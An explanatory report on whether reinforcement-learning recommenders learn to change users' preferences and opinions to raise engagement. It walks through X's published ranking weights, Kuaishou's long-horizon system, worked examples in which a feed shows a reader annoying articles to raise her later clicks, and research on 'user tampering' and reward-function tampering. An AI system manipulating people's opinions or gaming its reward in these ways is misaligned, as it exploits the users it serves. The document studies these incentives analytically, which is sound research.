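# Recommenders that learn to change users' opinions: reinforcement learning, engagement and feedback loops

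## What is the worry, and what must one know to follow it?

A recommender is a system that chooses which items a user sees, such as posts, videos, news articles or goods for sale, and in what order. The best-known recommenders fill the feeds of social networks and video sites. Their operators usually tune them to raise engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. Many operators depend on advertising income, and users who stay longer see more ads.

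A recommender can also learn by reinforcement learning (RL). The system shows an item, records the user's response and receives a score, called a reward. Over many rounds, it shifts towards the choices that bring the largest total reward. Because that total includes later rewards, it can depend on how an item changes the user as well as on whether the user clicks on it. Since 2017 several AI researchers have argued that such a system could learn to change what its users like or believe, either because changed users engage more or because its operator has set a particular opinion as the goal.

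### Early statements of the worry

François Chollet, a Google software engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, publicized the worry on 21 March 2018 in a Twitter thread about Facebook. As Nautilus reported in *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018), Facebook was then under scrutiny over Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that had assisted Donald Trump's election campaign and had improperly acquired information on 50 million Facebook users. Chollet thought the loss of privacy was the lesser problem. In the copy of the thread that Morlock Elloi (2018) sent to the nettime mailing list, he wrote that Facebook can both measure everything about its users and control what information they consume. A company with both powers could set up "an optimization loop for human behavior", in which it would observe the current state of its targets, adjust what they read, and repeat this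 until they showed the opinions and behaviour it wanted. A week later Chollet published an essay, *What Worries Me About AI*, in which he urged developers to give AI to users as a tool instead of manipulating them with it.

The thread mixes a claim about what someone could build with a claim about what already exists. Chollet wrote that if Facebook decides over many years which news and whose posts people see, it is "in effect, in control of your political beliefs and your worldview". The loop alone does not establish that, because a system can measure and act but have little effect, like a thermostat wired to a heater too small to warm the room. Chollet pointed to experiments in which Facebook had altered users' moods by adjusting their feeds, but changing a mood is different from changing a political belief.

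Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a different claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), one that doesn't depend on any company wanting to steer anyone. He wrote that content-selection algorithms typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the feed shows. The solution, he argued, is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show items that users like. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* reproduces the passage.

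A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable, so predictability alone doesn't produce clicks. It increases clicks when the user wants something and the system has trouble guessing what. Suppose a reader wants sport on half of all days and politics on the other half, with no outward sign of which. A feed with room for one article will get it right half the time. If the same reader comes to want politics every day, the feed can get it right every day, even though the reader's appetite for news hasn't grown. Russell then connects clicks to opinions by saying that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. The political half of his argument depends on this empirical claim, but he gives no data for it in the passage.

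Russell went on to list the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He was more guarded later. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he still held that these algorithms learn to make people more predictable, but wrote only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation. In *If We Succeed* (2022) he described, as a possibility, a machine that gradually moulds a person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll, Dragan, Russell and a colleague, tied the claim to a method of training, arguing that systems that optimise over a long horizon have a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. This version is easier to defend, because researchers can look for an incentive in the training objective without knowing whether it has led any working feed to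 shift preferences.

The forum post accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but questions whether this happens now. It argues that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from doing so would be lost in the noise and negligible compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. This is a fair objection to Russell's claim that systems already do this, but the incentive to make people more predictable would remain.

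Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) described the social feed as a reinforcement learning problem before either Chollet or Russell did. Their paper, *Unknowable Manipulators*, argues that a "curator algorithm" may learn to manipulate users "without the intention of the network operator" if it has detailed data on them, a way to find complicated strategies and a quick measure of how they respond. The paper grades manipulation by how openly it works, using the example of a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks. The owner can ask customers to buy another, put up advertisements of people enjoying themselves, or hand out free, very salty snacks. Online, a feed that earns money from energy drinks might show the advertisement to a tired student shortly before exams. A feed that had found the equivalent of the salty snacks would first show the student content chosen to exhaust them, or disturb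 their sleep over a longer period, and then show the advertisement.

Albanie and colleagues reasoned from cases and ran no experiment. In one case, a program playing an Atari boxing game learned to win by trapping its opponent in a corner. In another, companies discovered by trial and error during the 2016 US election that targeted false political stories drew clicks extremely well, so they produced as many as they could. People found that strategy, so the case is good evidence of what advertising revenue encourages but weaker evidence that an algorithm would find subtler ones.

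### Opinion change as a means and as the target

Chollet's loop and Russell's algorithm could run on the same machinery, but the system is rewarded for different things in each. Most of the later disagreements look different depending on which of the two a person has in mind.

In Russell's case, and in that of Albanie and colleagues, the reward counts only engagement or the resulting revenue. The system changes users' opinions only to the extent that doing so makes them click more. The operator may not intend or notice this. In the case that Chollet's thread describes, changing opinions is itself the goal. An operator decides what users should believe, finds a way to measure their beliefs, and rewards the system for bringing them closer to the chosen view. When Chollet restated the loop in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *François Chollet*, the host gave the example of making party allegiance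 the objective and turning everybody into a Republican or everybody into a Democrat. Chollet agreed. He also said that feed algorithms have no explicit political goal today, but that a totalitarian government could give them one if it took over a platform.

The two cases need different evidence. When the goal is engagement, one must show that changing users raises engagement and that training leads the system to exploit this. The incentive needs no proof when the operator explicitly sets an opinion as the goal, but it remains open whether a feed can move opinions far enough to matter and whether the operator can measure them well enough to reward the right thing. Both worries would shrink if feeds turned out to hardly move opinions. If it turned out only that training fails to pick up slow effects on users, the first worry would shrink, but an operator with an opinion target could still try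 quicker ways to change opinions.

In the interview, Chollet also said that feeds that maximise engagement already do harm, because fabricated news doesn't have to stick to the facts and can be as outrageous as it takes to get a click. This harm falls under neither case and requires no plan to change anyone. A feed that ranked every item by its chance of an immediate click would also favour such stories, and readers' opinions might shift as a by-product.

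### One user and one news feed

A hypothetical reader, Dana, opens a news app several times a day. Each time, the recommender chooses what to show her. Reinforcement learning has a small set of terms for describing this choice.

The state is what the system has on record about Dana at that moment. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) gives a typical form: a table of a user's recent clicks, by category of article and by period, such as the last hour, the last six hours and the last day. With ten categories and three periods, Dana's state is thirty numbers. The action is what the app shows her, either a single article or a set of them. The reward is the number the system is trained to increase, for instance 1 if she clicks and 0 if she does not. With an opinion target, the reward could instead be a score for how close her estimated opinion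 is to the chosen one, and the rest of the description would stay the same. The policy is the learned rule that takes a state and returns an action.

A further component, the transition function, connects one visit to the next. Kasirzadeh and Evans write it as T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to the new state s′. These probabilities reflect Dana's whole psychology, including her habits, her boredom and any effect that yesterday's article had on her. A system can therefore exploit an opinion without having any concept of one, as long as certain articles tend to lead to states in which later clicks are more likely and training picks up the pattern. Researchers call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process.

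Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of this sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

r₀ is the reward from the item the app shows now, r₁ the reward from the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 up to but usually not including 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. "Expected" means an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, since nobody knows for certain what Dana will click on.

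The discount factor γ largely determines the system's horizon, which is how far into the future rewards still count in training. With γ = 0, every term after the first disappears, so the system is myopic and picks whatever is most likely to get a click now. With γ = 0.9, a click ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of a click now, and with γ = 0.99, about 90%. Designers can also cut the sum off after a fixed number of steps. How long that is in real time depends on whether a step is, say, one refresh of the feed or one day.

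Suppose the app can show Dana either celebrity news or stories about a political quarrel. She clicks on celebrity news 60% of the time, and that rate stays the same. She has only a 30% chance of clicking on the first quarrel story, but once it has appeared in her feed, she clicks on 70% of later ones. The expected sums are 0.6/(1 − γ) for celebrity news and 0.3 + 0.7γ/(1 − γ) for the quarrel.

| Discount factor γ | Celebrity news | Political quarrel |
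|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

The quarrel is the better choice once γ, the weight on later clicks, exceeds 0.75. Dana and the articles are the same in every row, and only γ changes. With a long horizon, it is worth accepting a loss now to make the user more responsive later. The feed that tires out the student before showing the advertisement follows the same pattern.

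### Preferences, opinions and clicks

The sum does not record why Dana's later clicks went up. She may have come to enjoy political quarrels, learned enough from the first story to follow the rest, or taken a side.

A preference is a tendency to choose or enjoy some kind of content, while an opinion is a belief or attitude about the world. Dana can develop a strong preference for stories about immigration without changing her opinion of immigration. Much of the literature merges the two, and Kasirzadeh and Evans state in a footnote that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This matters little when discussing the incentive, since the reward is the same whichever of them changes, but it matters a good deal when someone treats a result about clicks as a result about political opinions.

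Kasirzadeh and Evans give an example of how little a click reveals. Two students, Alice and Bob, have just joined a platform. The feed has shown them the same three articles about student politics, and both have clicked on all three. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The system's records on the two are identical, yet if the next article is about federal politics, Alice is more likely to open it. To account for the difference, Kasirzadeh and Evans add a hidden variable to their model, representing the user's interests that recorded behaviour does not capture. This variable influences the next recorded state, and the feed's recommendations may in turn influence the variable. The system observes the first effect only through behaviour and does not observe the second at all.

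A person's clicks can change for several reasons other than a change of mind. One is new information. The writer of the forum post points out that a person who discovers a YouTube channel may go on to watch many of its videos without wanting anything new. Another is supply, because a reader whose feed fills up with politics will click on more politics even if her tastes stay the same. People also make mistakes. Russell observes in *If We Succeed* that a chess player who makes a losing move did not want to lose. Similarly, a reader who falls for a misleading headline has not shown a preference for the article beneath it. People also read and watch things they disagree with. Fridman told Chollet that he had watched a documentary on the flat-earth theory, learned a lot and was glad he had seen it. A recommender would have correctly logged him as a satisfied viewer, but it would have been a mistake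 to infer from this that he believed the earth was flat.

A steady click rate also doesn't show that a reader's opinions have stayed the same. Someone who reads the politics section every morning can switch parties over a year without clicking any more or less often. To find out whether Dana's opinions have changed, someone has to ask her about them before and after. Showing that the feed changed them also requires asking similar readers who saw a different feed.

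## How do feeds rank content today, and where is reinforcement learning used?

Engagement ranking counts only the first term of the reward sum G, the user's immediate response. X (formerly Twitter) has published enough code for outsiders to follow the method from start to finish. It first released ranking code in March 2023, then published a rebuilt version in January 2026, when its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). A much larger release on 13 August 2026 added the weights X gives different kinds of reaction.

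### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

Suppose Dana opens X to its default feed, For You. A program named Home Mixer first fetches X's records on her, mainly the accounts she follows and the posts she recently liked, replied to or shared. The guide that accompanies X's code describes the next stages (X, 2026).

The program collects candidates from two main sources. A store called Thunder holds recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts Dana follows. The program finds posts from other accounts with a model called Phoenix, which converts Dana's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and picks the posts whose numbers best match hers. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted blog walk-through of the August code, puts the combined pool at a few thousand posts.

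Filters then remove duplicates, posts Dana has already seen, and posts from accounts she has blocked or muted. A second part of Phoenix predicts her reaction to each remaining post. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. It returns a separate probability for each action Dana might take, such as liking the post, replying, reposting, following the author, blocking the author or reporting the post. According to X, engineers no longer choose by hand which facts about a user to give the model, which instead uses the sequence of her past reactions. Dana's state in this system is more like a record of her behaviour than the table of thirty numbers in the earlier example.

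The program multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. It keeps 50 and runs a last check for spam, violence and deleted posts. According to JOPR, Dana sees 35 of them, and the extra posts fill any gaps left when the last check removes something.

### Two posts and three actions

The central formula is short:

Score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this user will take action i on this post, and wᵢ is the weight of that action. Antipov (2026) lists the August weights in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), a report on the Russian security news site SecurityLab. The positive weights are 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link. The negative weights are larger in magnitude, at −31.2 for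 blocking the author, −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −58.8 for muting and −234 for a report.

This example compares two posts, a photo of the city's new tram and an angry post about a political quarrel, using only three of the actions. The probabilities are invented, but the weights are X's.

| Action | Weight | Tram: chance | Tram: points | Quarrel: chance | Quarrel: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
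| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Total | | | 0.057 | | 0.134 |

Dana is more than twice as likely to like the tram photo, but the quarrel ranks higher because a reply has ten times the weight of a like. But if the predicted chance of her tapping "not interested" on the quarrel were 0.4% instead of 0.2%, the quarrel's total would drop to 0.047 and the tram photo would rank first.

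In August, many people misread the large negative weights. The weight for a report is 468 times the size of the weight for a like (234 versus 0.5), so users began to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov recounts that X's developers added a note to the code the next day, explaining that the weights multiply a prediction about one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. The developers put the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of the probability of a like. If Dana has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the post's score and the report subtracts 0.023.

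In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish between estimating how Dana will react, which is a forecast that data can show to be wrong, and deciding how much a reply is worth, which is the platform's judgement. X has changed its reply weight from 13.5 in the 2023 version to 5 as of August 2026. At the 2023 weight, the quarrel's 4% chance of a reply would have earned 0.54 points instead of 0.20.

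Li and Gao are more concerned that the formula adds reactions together than with the weights it gives them. Adding them lets a high score for one reaction make up for a low score for another, so a post that Dana would never answer can still reach the top on likes alone. They rebuilt the 2023 ranker, calibrated a simulation on posts about the 2024 US election, and compared posts linking to websites of low and high credibility. Changing the weights did little to close the gap in exposure between the two groups and sometimes widened it. A rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did reduce the gap.

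Their explanation is that likes and reposts are quick reactions while replies and quotes take thought. The data partly support this, since replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with low-credibility posts and 46.4% of the engagement with high-credibility posts that had the same total engagement. But people also type insults without much thought, and in Dana's case the quarrel gains from replies. The result also comes from a simulation of a ranker that X has since replaced.

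### Adjustments to the score

X also adjusts scores for reasons other than Dana's predicted reaction to each post. One rule multiplies the score of posts from accounts she doesn't follow by 0.75, which would lower the quarrel's score from 0.134 to 0.100 if she didn't follow its author. JOPR also describes a bonus for original posts by people Dana follows who also follow her, which raises the reply weight from 5 to 20. If one of them posted the tram photo, its score would rise to 0.207 and it would rank above the quarrel, even with the same predictions about how Dana would react.

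Other rules limit repetition. The second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%, and no later post keeps less than 25%. A further step rearranges the highest-ranked posts to show fewer near-copies, which lowers predicted engagement somewhat. These rules work within a single feed, so they stop one prolific author from filling Dana's screen today but don't track whether her reading has narrowed since last year.

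### What X has published and what it has kept back

In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found 13 places where decisions about the timeline depended on something X had not released. They examined the 2025 update of the older of X's two code collections, about 615,000 lines, and traced each decision backwards from the finished timeline. One of the gaps concerned the ranking weights. The code listed 30 weights but set them all to 0.0, because X's servers load the real values while running, so a reader could learn which reactions the system predicted but not which ones raised a post's ranking.

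The August 2026 release closed that gap for the newer system. It also included the code that trains Phoenix, with artificial data and scaled-down settings for outsiders who want to experiment. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X says external researchers trained and ran Phoenix on their own before the release. That is good evidence that the code works, but weaker evidence about how Dana's feed is ranked, because outsiders can't confirm that X's servers run the same code with the same settings.

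X has not released the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports the company's explanation that spammers could use them to evade detection. The omission also leaves gaps in what outsiders can learn about ranking. In *X AI Algorithm Update*, Mick, an X user who studies each release with the help of an AI model, describes labels that Grok attaches to posts that fish for replies. X says a post with this label earns no points for predicted replies, but Mick could not find the final switch that turns the rule on, so he could only guess that it was active.

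Even a complete release would not make it easy to understand how the feed ranks posts. The old formula had human-made parts that a critic could point to, while the new one relies mostly on a transformer whose behaviour depends on its training data. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment on a release before August, Wiedemann judged that code less transparent than people might at first assume.

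The public record contains no sign that X rewards its feed for changing opinions, but it does not settle the question. The August weights described so far all apply to users' actions rather than their beliefs. In the 2025 code, Grok labels posts by political inclination, with values such as left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for metrics. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input that contradicted this, although the system can log how many posts of each kind it served to a given user. They could not rule out that unreleased services use the label.

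Firmer evidence shows that an operator can build its commercial aims into a ranking. X sells a blue checkmark as part of a subscription, and its 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors who had one by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for other viewers. By 2025 X had dropped these multipliers or left them in code that no longer runs. The checkmark remained an input to the ranking model, but Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether it still raises an author's ranking.

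### Bandits: trying things out without planning

A system that always shows the highest-scoring post has trouble correcting its mistakes. If it wrongly predicts that Dana dislikes posts about chess, it never shows her any, so it gets no data that would correct the prediction. Bandit methods address this problem. They are named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must divide the money between the one that has paid best so far and others that might be better.

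If 8 out of 100 viewers have liked one post and none of five viewers have liked a new one, the first post has the better record, but five viewers are too few to judge the new post by. A common bandit method draws a random like rate for each post from the range of rates that fit its record, then shows the post with the higher draw. The new post's range is wide, so it sometimes gets the higher draw and is shown. As more people see it, the range narrows, and the method keeps showing it only if people like it.

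X's August code contains a bandit of this kind for new posts, but JOPR found it switched off. The default is a simpler rule that moves a post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. Engineers set the amount of exploration in advance, and the system doesn't calculate when trying out a new post is worth the lost engagement.

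A bandit can accept a worse result now for the sake of a better one later, which makes it look like a planner. But it makes this sacrifice only to gain information. The standard method assumes that Dana's tastes stay the same whatever it has shown her, so it has no reason to show her something in order to change how she will respond next week. In the earlier example of the quarrel stories, a bandit might try several and discover by luck that Dana clicks more on the later ones. It would not put up with the poor first result because it expected the story to change her. (Systems that never plan can still change users by other routes, through feedback loops.)

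### Recommenders that count later steps

Reinforcement learning drops the assumption that Dana stays the same. The system still explores, but it also estimates how today's choice will change the state Dana is in when it makes tomorrow's choice.

Reinforcement learning (RL) became famous for solving problems where mistakes do little harm. A program learning a board game can play millions of rounds against itself, but a video site has no accurate simulator of its users. It must use logs of what people did under an earlier version of the recommender to estimate how a different version would have performed, a task known as off-policy learning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that RL methods are sensitive to their settings and can converge on a poor policy without any sign of failure. An engagement ranker is easier to check, because the company knows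 within minutes whether the user clicked.

YouTube was an early large-scale user of RL. In 2019 Google researchers described a recommender they had trained with REINFORCE, an RL algorithm that makes a choice more likely when high rewards have followed it. The state summarised a user's past activity, the actions were videos to recommend, and the reward depended on how the user responded to them. In live tests, watch time changed by less than one percent. A change that small can matter a great deal to YouTube's business, but it makes little difference to how long the average person watches. Facebook had opened its own RL platform, Horizon, to outside developers in 2018. Facebook used Horizon to train policies for tasks such as choosing notifications, so we can infer little from it about how the main news feed worked.

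*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by employees of the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes a long-term optimisation system at the company. The system is meant to raise the value of the whole relationship between a viewer and a video author. The paper describes this relationship as a progression in which the viewer clicks on an author's video, later follows the author, and eventually sends gifts, which bring in money.

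The state describes the viewer, the author and their history together, including total watch time, the number of gifts and the time since their last interaction. The system doesn't choose videos directly. An ordinary ranker scores them first, and the action is a number a that raises or lowers an author's score:

final score = rank score × (c + a × w)ᵇ

The engineers fix b, c and w. With b, c and w all set to 1, an action of 0.5 would raise an author's score by half. The reward has four parts, each worth 1 when the viewer clicks, watches for long enough to count as an effective view, follows the author, or sends a gift, and 0 otherwise. The system learns a separate long-term value for each part from this equation:

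Q*(s, a) = r + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. It equals the immediate reward r plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states. The system can therefore promote an author whose video Dana will probably skip today if showing it makes a later follow or gift more likely.

In most RL recommenders, one step is one request for new content, but Li and colleagues count one step each time the same viewer and author interact. A horizon of ten steps therefore covers ten days for an author Dana watches daily, but ten weeks for one she watches weekly.

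To learn from an interaction, this system needs the state at the next one, which may come months later. Kuaishou cannot store the full history of hundreds of millions of viewers with every author they have seen, and Li and colleagues could match an interaction with the one before it only 47% of the time. They therefore trained a second model to predict the next state from the current one, and used its predictions to train the system.

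Errors in the predicted states carry over into the estimated values. Li and colleagues prove that the error in the value is at most Lε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest error in a predicted state and L measures how sharply the reward can change between similar states. With γ = 0.9 the bound is 100 times Lε, and with γ = 0.99 it is 10,000 times. This is the worst case, and typical errors may be far smaller, but it illustrates why companies cannot simply raise γ to get a system that plans for years. Learning is also harder because the most valuable events are rare. About 3% of the training examples contain a click, but only 0.01% contain a gift, so the system uses what it learns from clicks and views to help it learn about gifts.

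Li and colleagues report that their recommender produced higher user satisfaction and platform profits than the methods they compared it with in live A/B tests, in which the company gives different groups of users different versions of the recommender. They also found that deeper interaction between viewers and authors is correlated with higher revenue and more time in the app, and they treat this as evidence that strengthening these relationships directly increases growth. The correlation alone does not establish that, and it is weaker evidence than the A/B tests, because people who already love an author will both watch more and spend more.

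The Kuaishou system is an especially clear example of a recommender that a company rewards for users' later behaviour. Its rewards explicitly favour turning casual viewers into devoted ones. This report classes that attachment to particular authors as a preference. None of the four rewards refers to an opinion, and the formula does not distinguish between authors who sing, cook or talk about politics.

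### How far ahead deployed feeds look

On the published evidence, X seems to rank posts only by Dana's likely immediate responses. The formula contains no discount factor and no term for her next visit. Some of its weights do account indirectly for later effects. For example, a follow is worth 4 points, eight times as much as a like, and after Dana follows an author, X will keep offering her that author's posts. But the model predicts only whether she will follow, and people set the weight that stands in for the later effects.

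The public knows less about most other large feeds. Platforms rarely publish ranking code in such detail, and their public statements tend to concern the technology. Mark Zuckerberg told investors, in remarks quoted by Bekavac and Mayer, that Meta was merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A language model can power a one-step ranker or a system trained on months of behaviour, so readers cannot infer from this how far ahead Meta's recommenders optimise. Research papers may describe an RL system that handled live traffic during a test, but readers cannot assume that the same system still runs a year later or that it serves every user.

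Even when the ranking formula is public, the people who tune it can make it favor long-term effects. A company could try two sets of weights on two groups of users, wait a month, and keep whichever set brought more people back. The system would still rank posts by looking one step ahead, but the company would be choosing weights for effects that took weeks to appear. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, an analysis of the 2023 release, notes that platforms adjust their weights often. By Mick's count, X changed the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, then to −53.07 and −55.72 in November and after. The first two changes are exactly ten percent each, which suggests that a person or a program with a fixed step size set the values, rather than a model learning them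 from data. X's code shows these changes, but not which result the company was looking at when it made them, or how long it had waited for that result.

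## Why would a recommender rewarded only for engagement change opinions?

In the example of the political quarrel, a feed with a long horizon did best by accepting fewer clicks at first to get more later. In the same way, such a feed can do better by changing a reader's opinions, even when it is rewarded only for clicks.

### Thirty articles for a left-leaning reader

The numbers in this example are invented. Dana leans left, and the app shows her thirty political articles, one at a time. She clicks on a left-wing article with probability 0.3 and on a right-wing one with probability 0.1. Right-wing articles annoy her, and each one the app shows her, whether or not she clicks on it, multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.2 from then on.

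If the app shows only left-wing articles, the expected number of clicks is 30 × 0.3 = 9. If it shows five right-wing articles first, those bring in only 0.5 clicks, compared with 1.5 for five left-wing ones. But Dana's probability of clicking on a left-wing article then rises to 0.3 × 1.2⁵, or about 0.75, so showing left-wing articles for the remaining 25 brings in 18.7 clicks, for a total of about 19.2.

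| Expected clicks after | 1 step | 4 steps | 5 steps | 8 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing articles only | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 2.40 | 9.00 |
| One right-wing article, then left-wing | 0.10 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 2.62 | 10.54 |
| Five right-wing articles, then left-wing | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.74 | 19.16 |

A one-step system compares 0.3 expected clicks for the left-wing article with 0.1 for the right-wing one and shows the left-wing article. It repeats that comparison at every step, so it never gives up clicks now to get more later. Showing a single right-wing article loses 0.2 clicks immediately but adds 0.06 at each later step, so it increases total clicks once the horizon reaches five steps. Showing five in a row increases the total once the horizon reaches eight steps. With a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon, showing a single right-wing article increases the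 discounted total once γ exceeds about 0.77.

The rule that annoyance makes Dana keener on her own side is adapted from a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans. They based their version, which they describe as greatly simplified, on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and others, which found that seeing a lot of content from the opposing side can make people more polarised. They also cap the click probability at 0.75, because a user who clicks on everything would be unrealistic. Under that cap, the best number of right-wing articles to open with is five, because a sixth would raise Dana's click probability by less than half a percentage point.

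As with the quarrel stories, the app gets the same ten extra clicks whether Dana's opinions have hardened or she is just in a worse mood.

### The path through a hidden opinion

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams of causes and effects, called causal influence diagrams, to find out whether a system could gain by changing something. The diagrams have one kind of node for the system's decision, another for its reward and a third for everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. In one example, a content recommender's choice of posts affects clicks directly, since some posts are more appealing than others. The choice also affects the user's opinion, which in turn affects clicks.

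Everitt and colleagues say a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can influence its reward through that variable. To separate the effect through opinion from the direct effect, they ask how likely the user would be to click on the post she was going to see anyway if she held the opinion that a different post would have given her. Dana's probability of clicking on a left-wing article is 0.36 with the opinion she would hold after seeing a right-wing article, and 0.30 with the opinion she would hold otherwise. The difference of 0.06 is the part of the effect that passes through her opinion, whatever she thought of the right-wing article itself.

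Kasirzadeh and Evans stretch this diagram over several visits and add the hidden variable from their example of Alice and Bob, the two students with identical click records. They write it θ. One path in their diagram runs

Aₓ → θₓ₊₁ → Sₓ₊₂ → Rₓ₊₁

Here Aₓ is what the app shows at step x, θₓ₊₁ is Dana's hidden opinion one step later, Sₓ₊₂ is the app's record of her after it shows her the next article, and Rₓ₊₁ is the reward for that next article. Other paths go from recommendation to recorded behaviour to reward without passing through θ. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard these paths as intended and safe, since the recommender's job is to choose articles that Dana will click on.

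A one-step system ignores the trade because its training counts only Rₓ. What the app shows at step x can change Dana's opinion, but that change can affect the reward only from step x + 1 onwards, so it earns no credit.

A path in a diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. The system has what Kasirzadeh and Evans call an instrumental goal only if it can change the hidden opinion and doing so raises the expected reward. If each right-wing article multiplied Dana's interest in left-wing ones by 0.8 instead of 1.2, the diagram would have the same arrows, but showing her right-wing articles would lose clicks both now and later.

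They use this to define two terms. User tampering is learnable if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinion at one or more steps. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Without that effect, Dana's click probabilities would never change, and the same training would produce a feed of only left-wing articles. A recommender that opens Dana's feed with right-wing articles therefore exploits tampering. A recommender can exploit tampering only if tampering is learnable, but even then it may not, because training may fail to find the strategy.

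The second definition is useful because it separates a strategy from a side effect. Suppose left-wing articles slowly moved Dana to the left, and a feed showed them only because she clicks on them. The feed would change her, but it would not count as exploiting anything, because it would have shown her the same articles even if they had left her unchanged. However, the definition does not require harm. A feed that showed Dana a beginner's guide to chess to help her enjoy later chess articles would also meet it. The definition is also hard to apply outside a simulation, because a company cannot retrain its feed on people whom content does not affect, as a programmer can by setting Dana's multiplier to 1.

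Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that learnable tampering is "practically uniformly present" among the leading RL designs. Their diagram supports only the weaker claim that all these designs contain a path from recommendations through users' opinions to the reward. By their own first definition, tampering is learnable only if changing users' opinions would raise the reward. That depends on how users behave, which a diagram of the software can't show.

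### The scoring rule stays the same

AI researchers had already described a related failure, reward-function tampering, in which a system interferes with how its own work is scored. For example, a household robot might estimate its owner's wishes from what she tells it and earn reward according to its current estimate. It could raise its score by steering the estimate towards something easy to satisfy, such as not minding a dirty floor, without changing her actual wishes.

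Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender that changes Dana is not doing the same thing, although it seems to be because her reaction decides whether it scores. The app's scoring rule gives one point for a click both before and after Dana changes, but the probability that a left-wing article leads to a click is different. That probability belongs to the transition function, the part of the model that describes how the world responds to the system, so they class user tampering as "transition tampering".

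The robot's case also differs because its owner's wishes exist independently of it, so anyone who knew them could tell how wrong its estimate had become. Dana's opinions don't provide a fixed standard for comparison, because the feed helps shape them. Most recommenders also store only her behaviour and make no explicit estimate of her opinions that they could corrupt.

This affects which remedies are available. Several proposed fixes for reward-function tampering work only if the hidden quantity does not affect the system's next state. A recommender cannot meet that condition, because its state consists largely of Dana's past behaviour, which her opinions partly determine. If engineers removed that behaviour from the state, the system would have nothing to learn from. Kasirzadeh and Evans think engineers could in principle adapt one fix by scoring the system on the clicks that an early model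 of Dana predicts, but such a model goes out of date when she changes for reasons of her own.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, instead model the same problem with a reward function that changes along with the person. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, while their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has a family of them, written R_θ. Here θ is the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how the person would judge an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs or emotions. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a leads to both a new state of the world, s′, and a new cognitive state, θ′.

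Someone then has to decide which of a person's states of mind to judge by. One option, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, is to score each moment by the person's state of mind at that moment and add up the scores. They argue that RL recommenders in effect maximise this total, because each click reflects the user's state of mind when she clicks.

The two models lead to the same behaviour under this objective. Including θ in the state allows a return to a single reward function, and on the most straightforward reading the result is again real-time reward. The dynamic-reward model also lets us ask how an earlier or later version of the person would have scored the same event.

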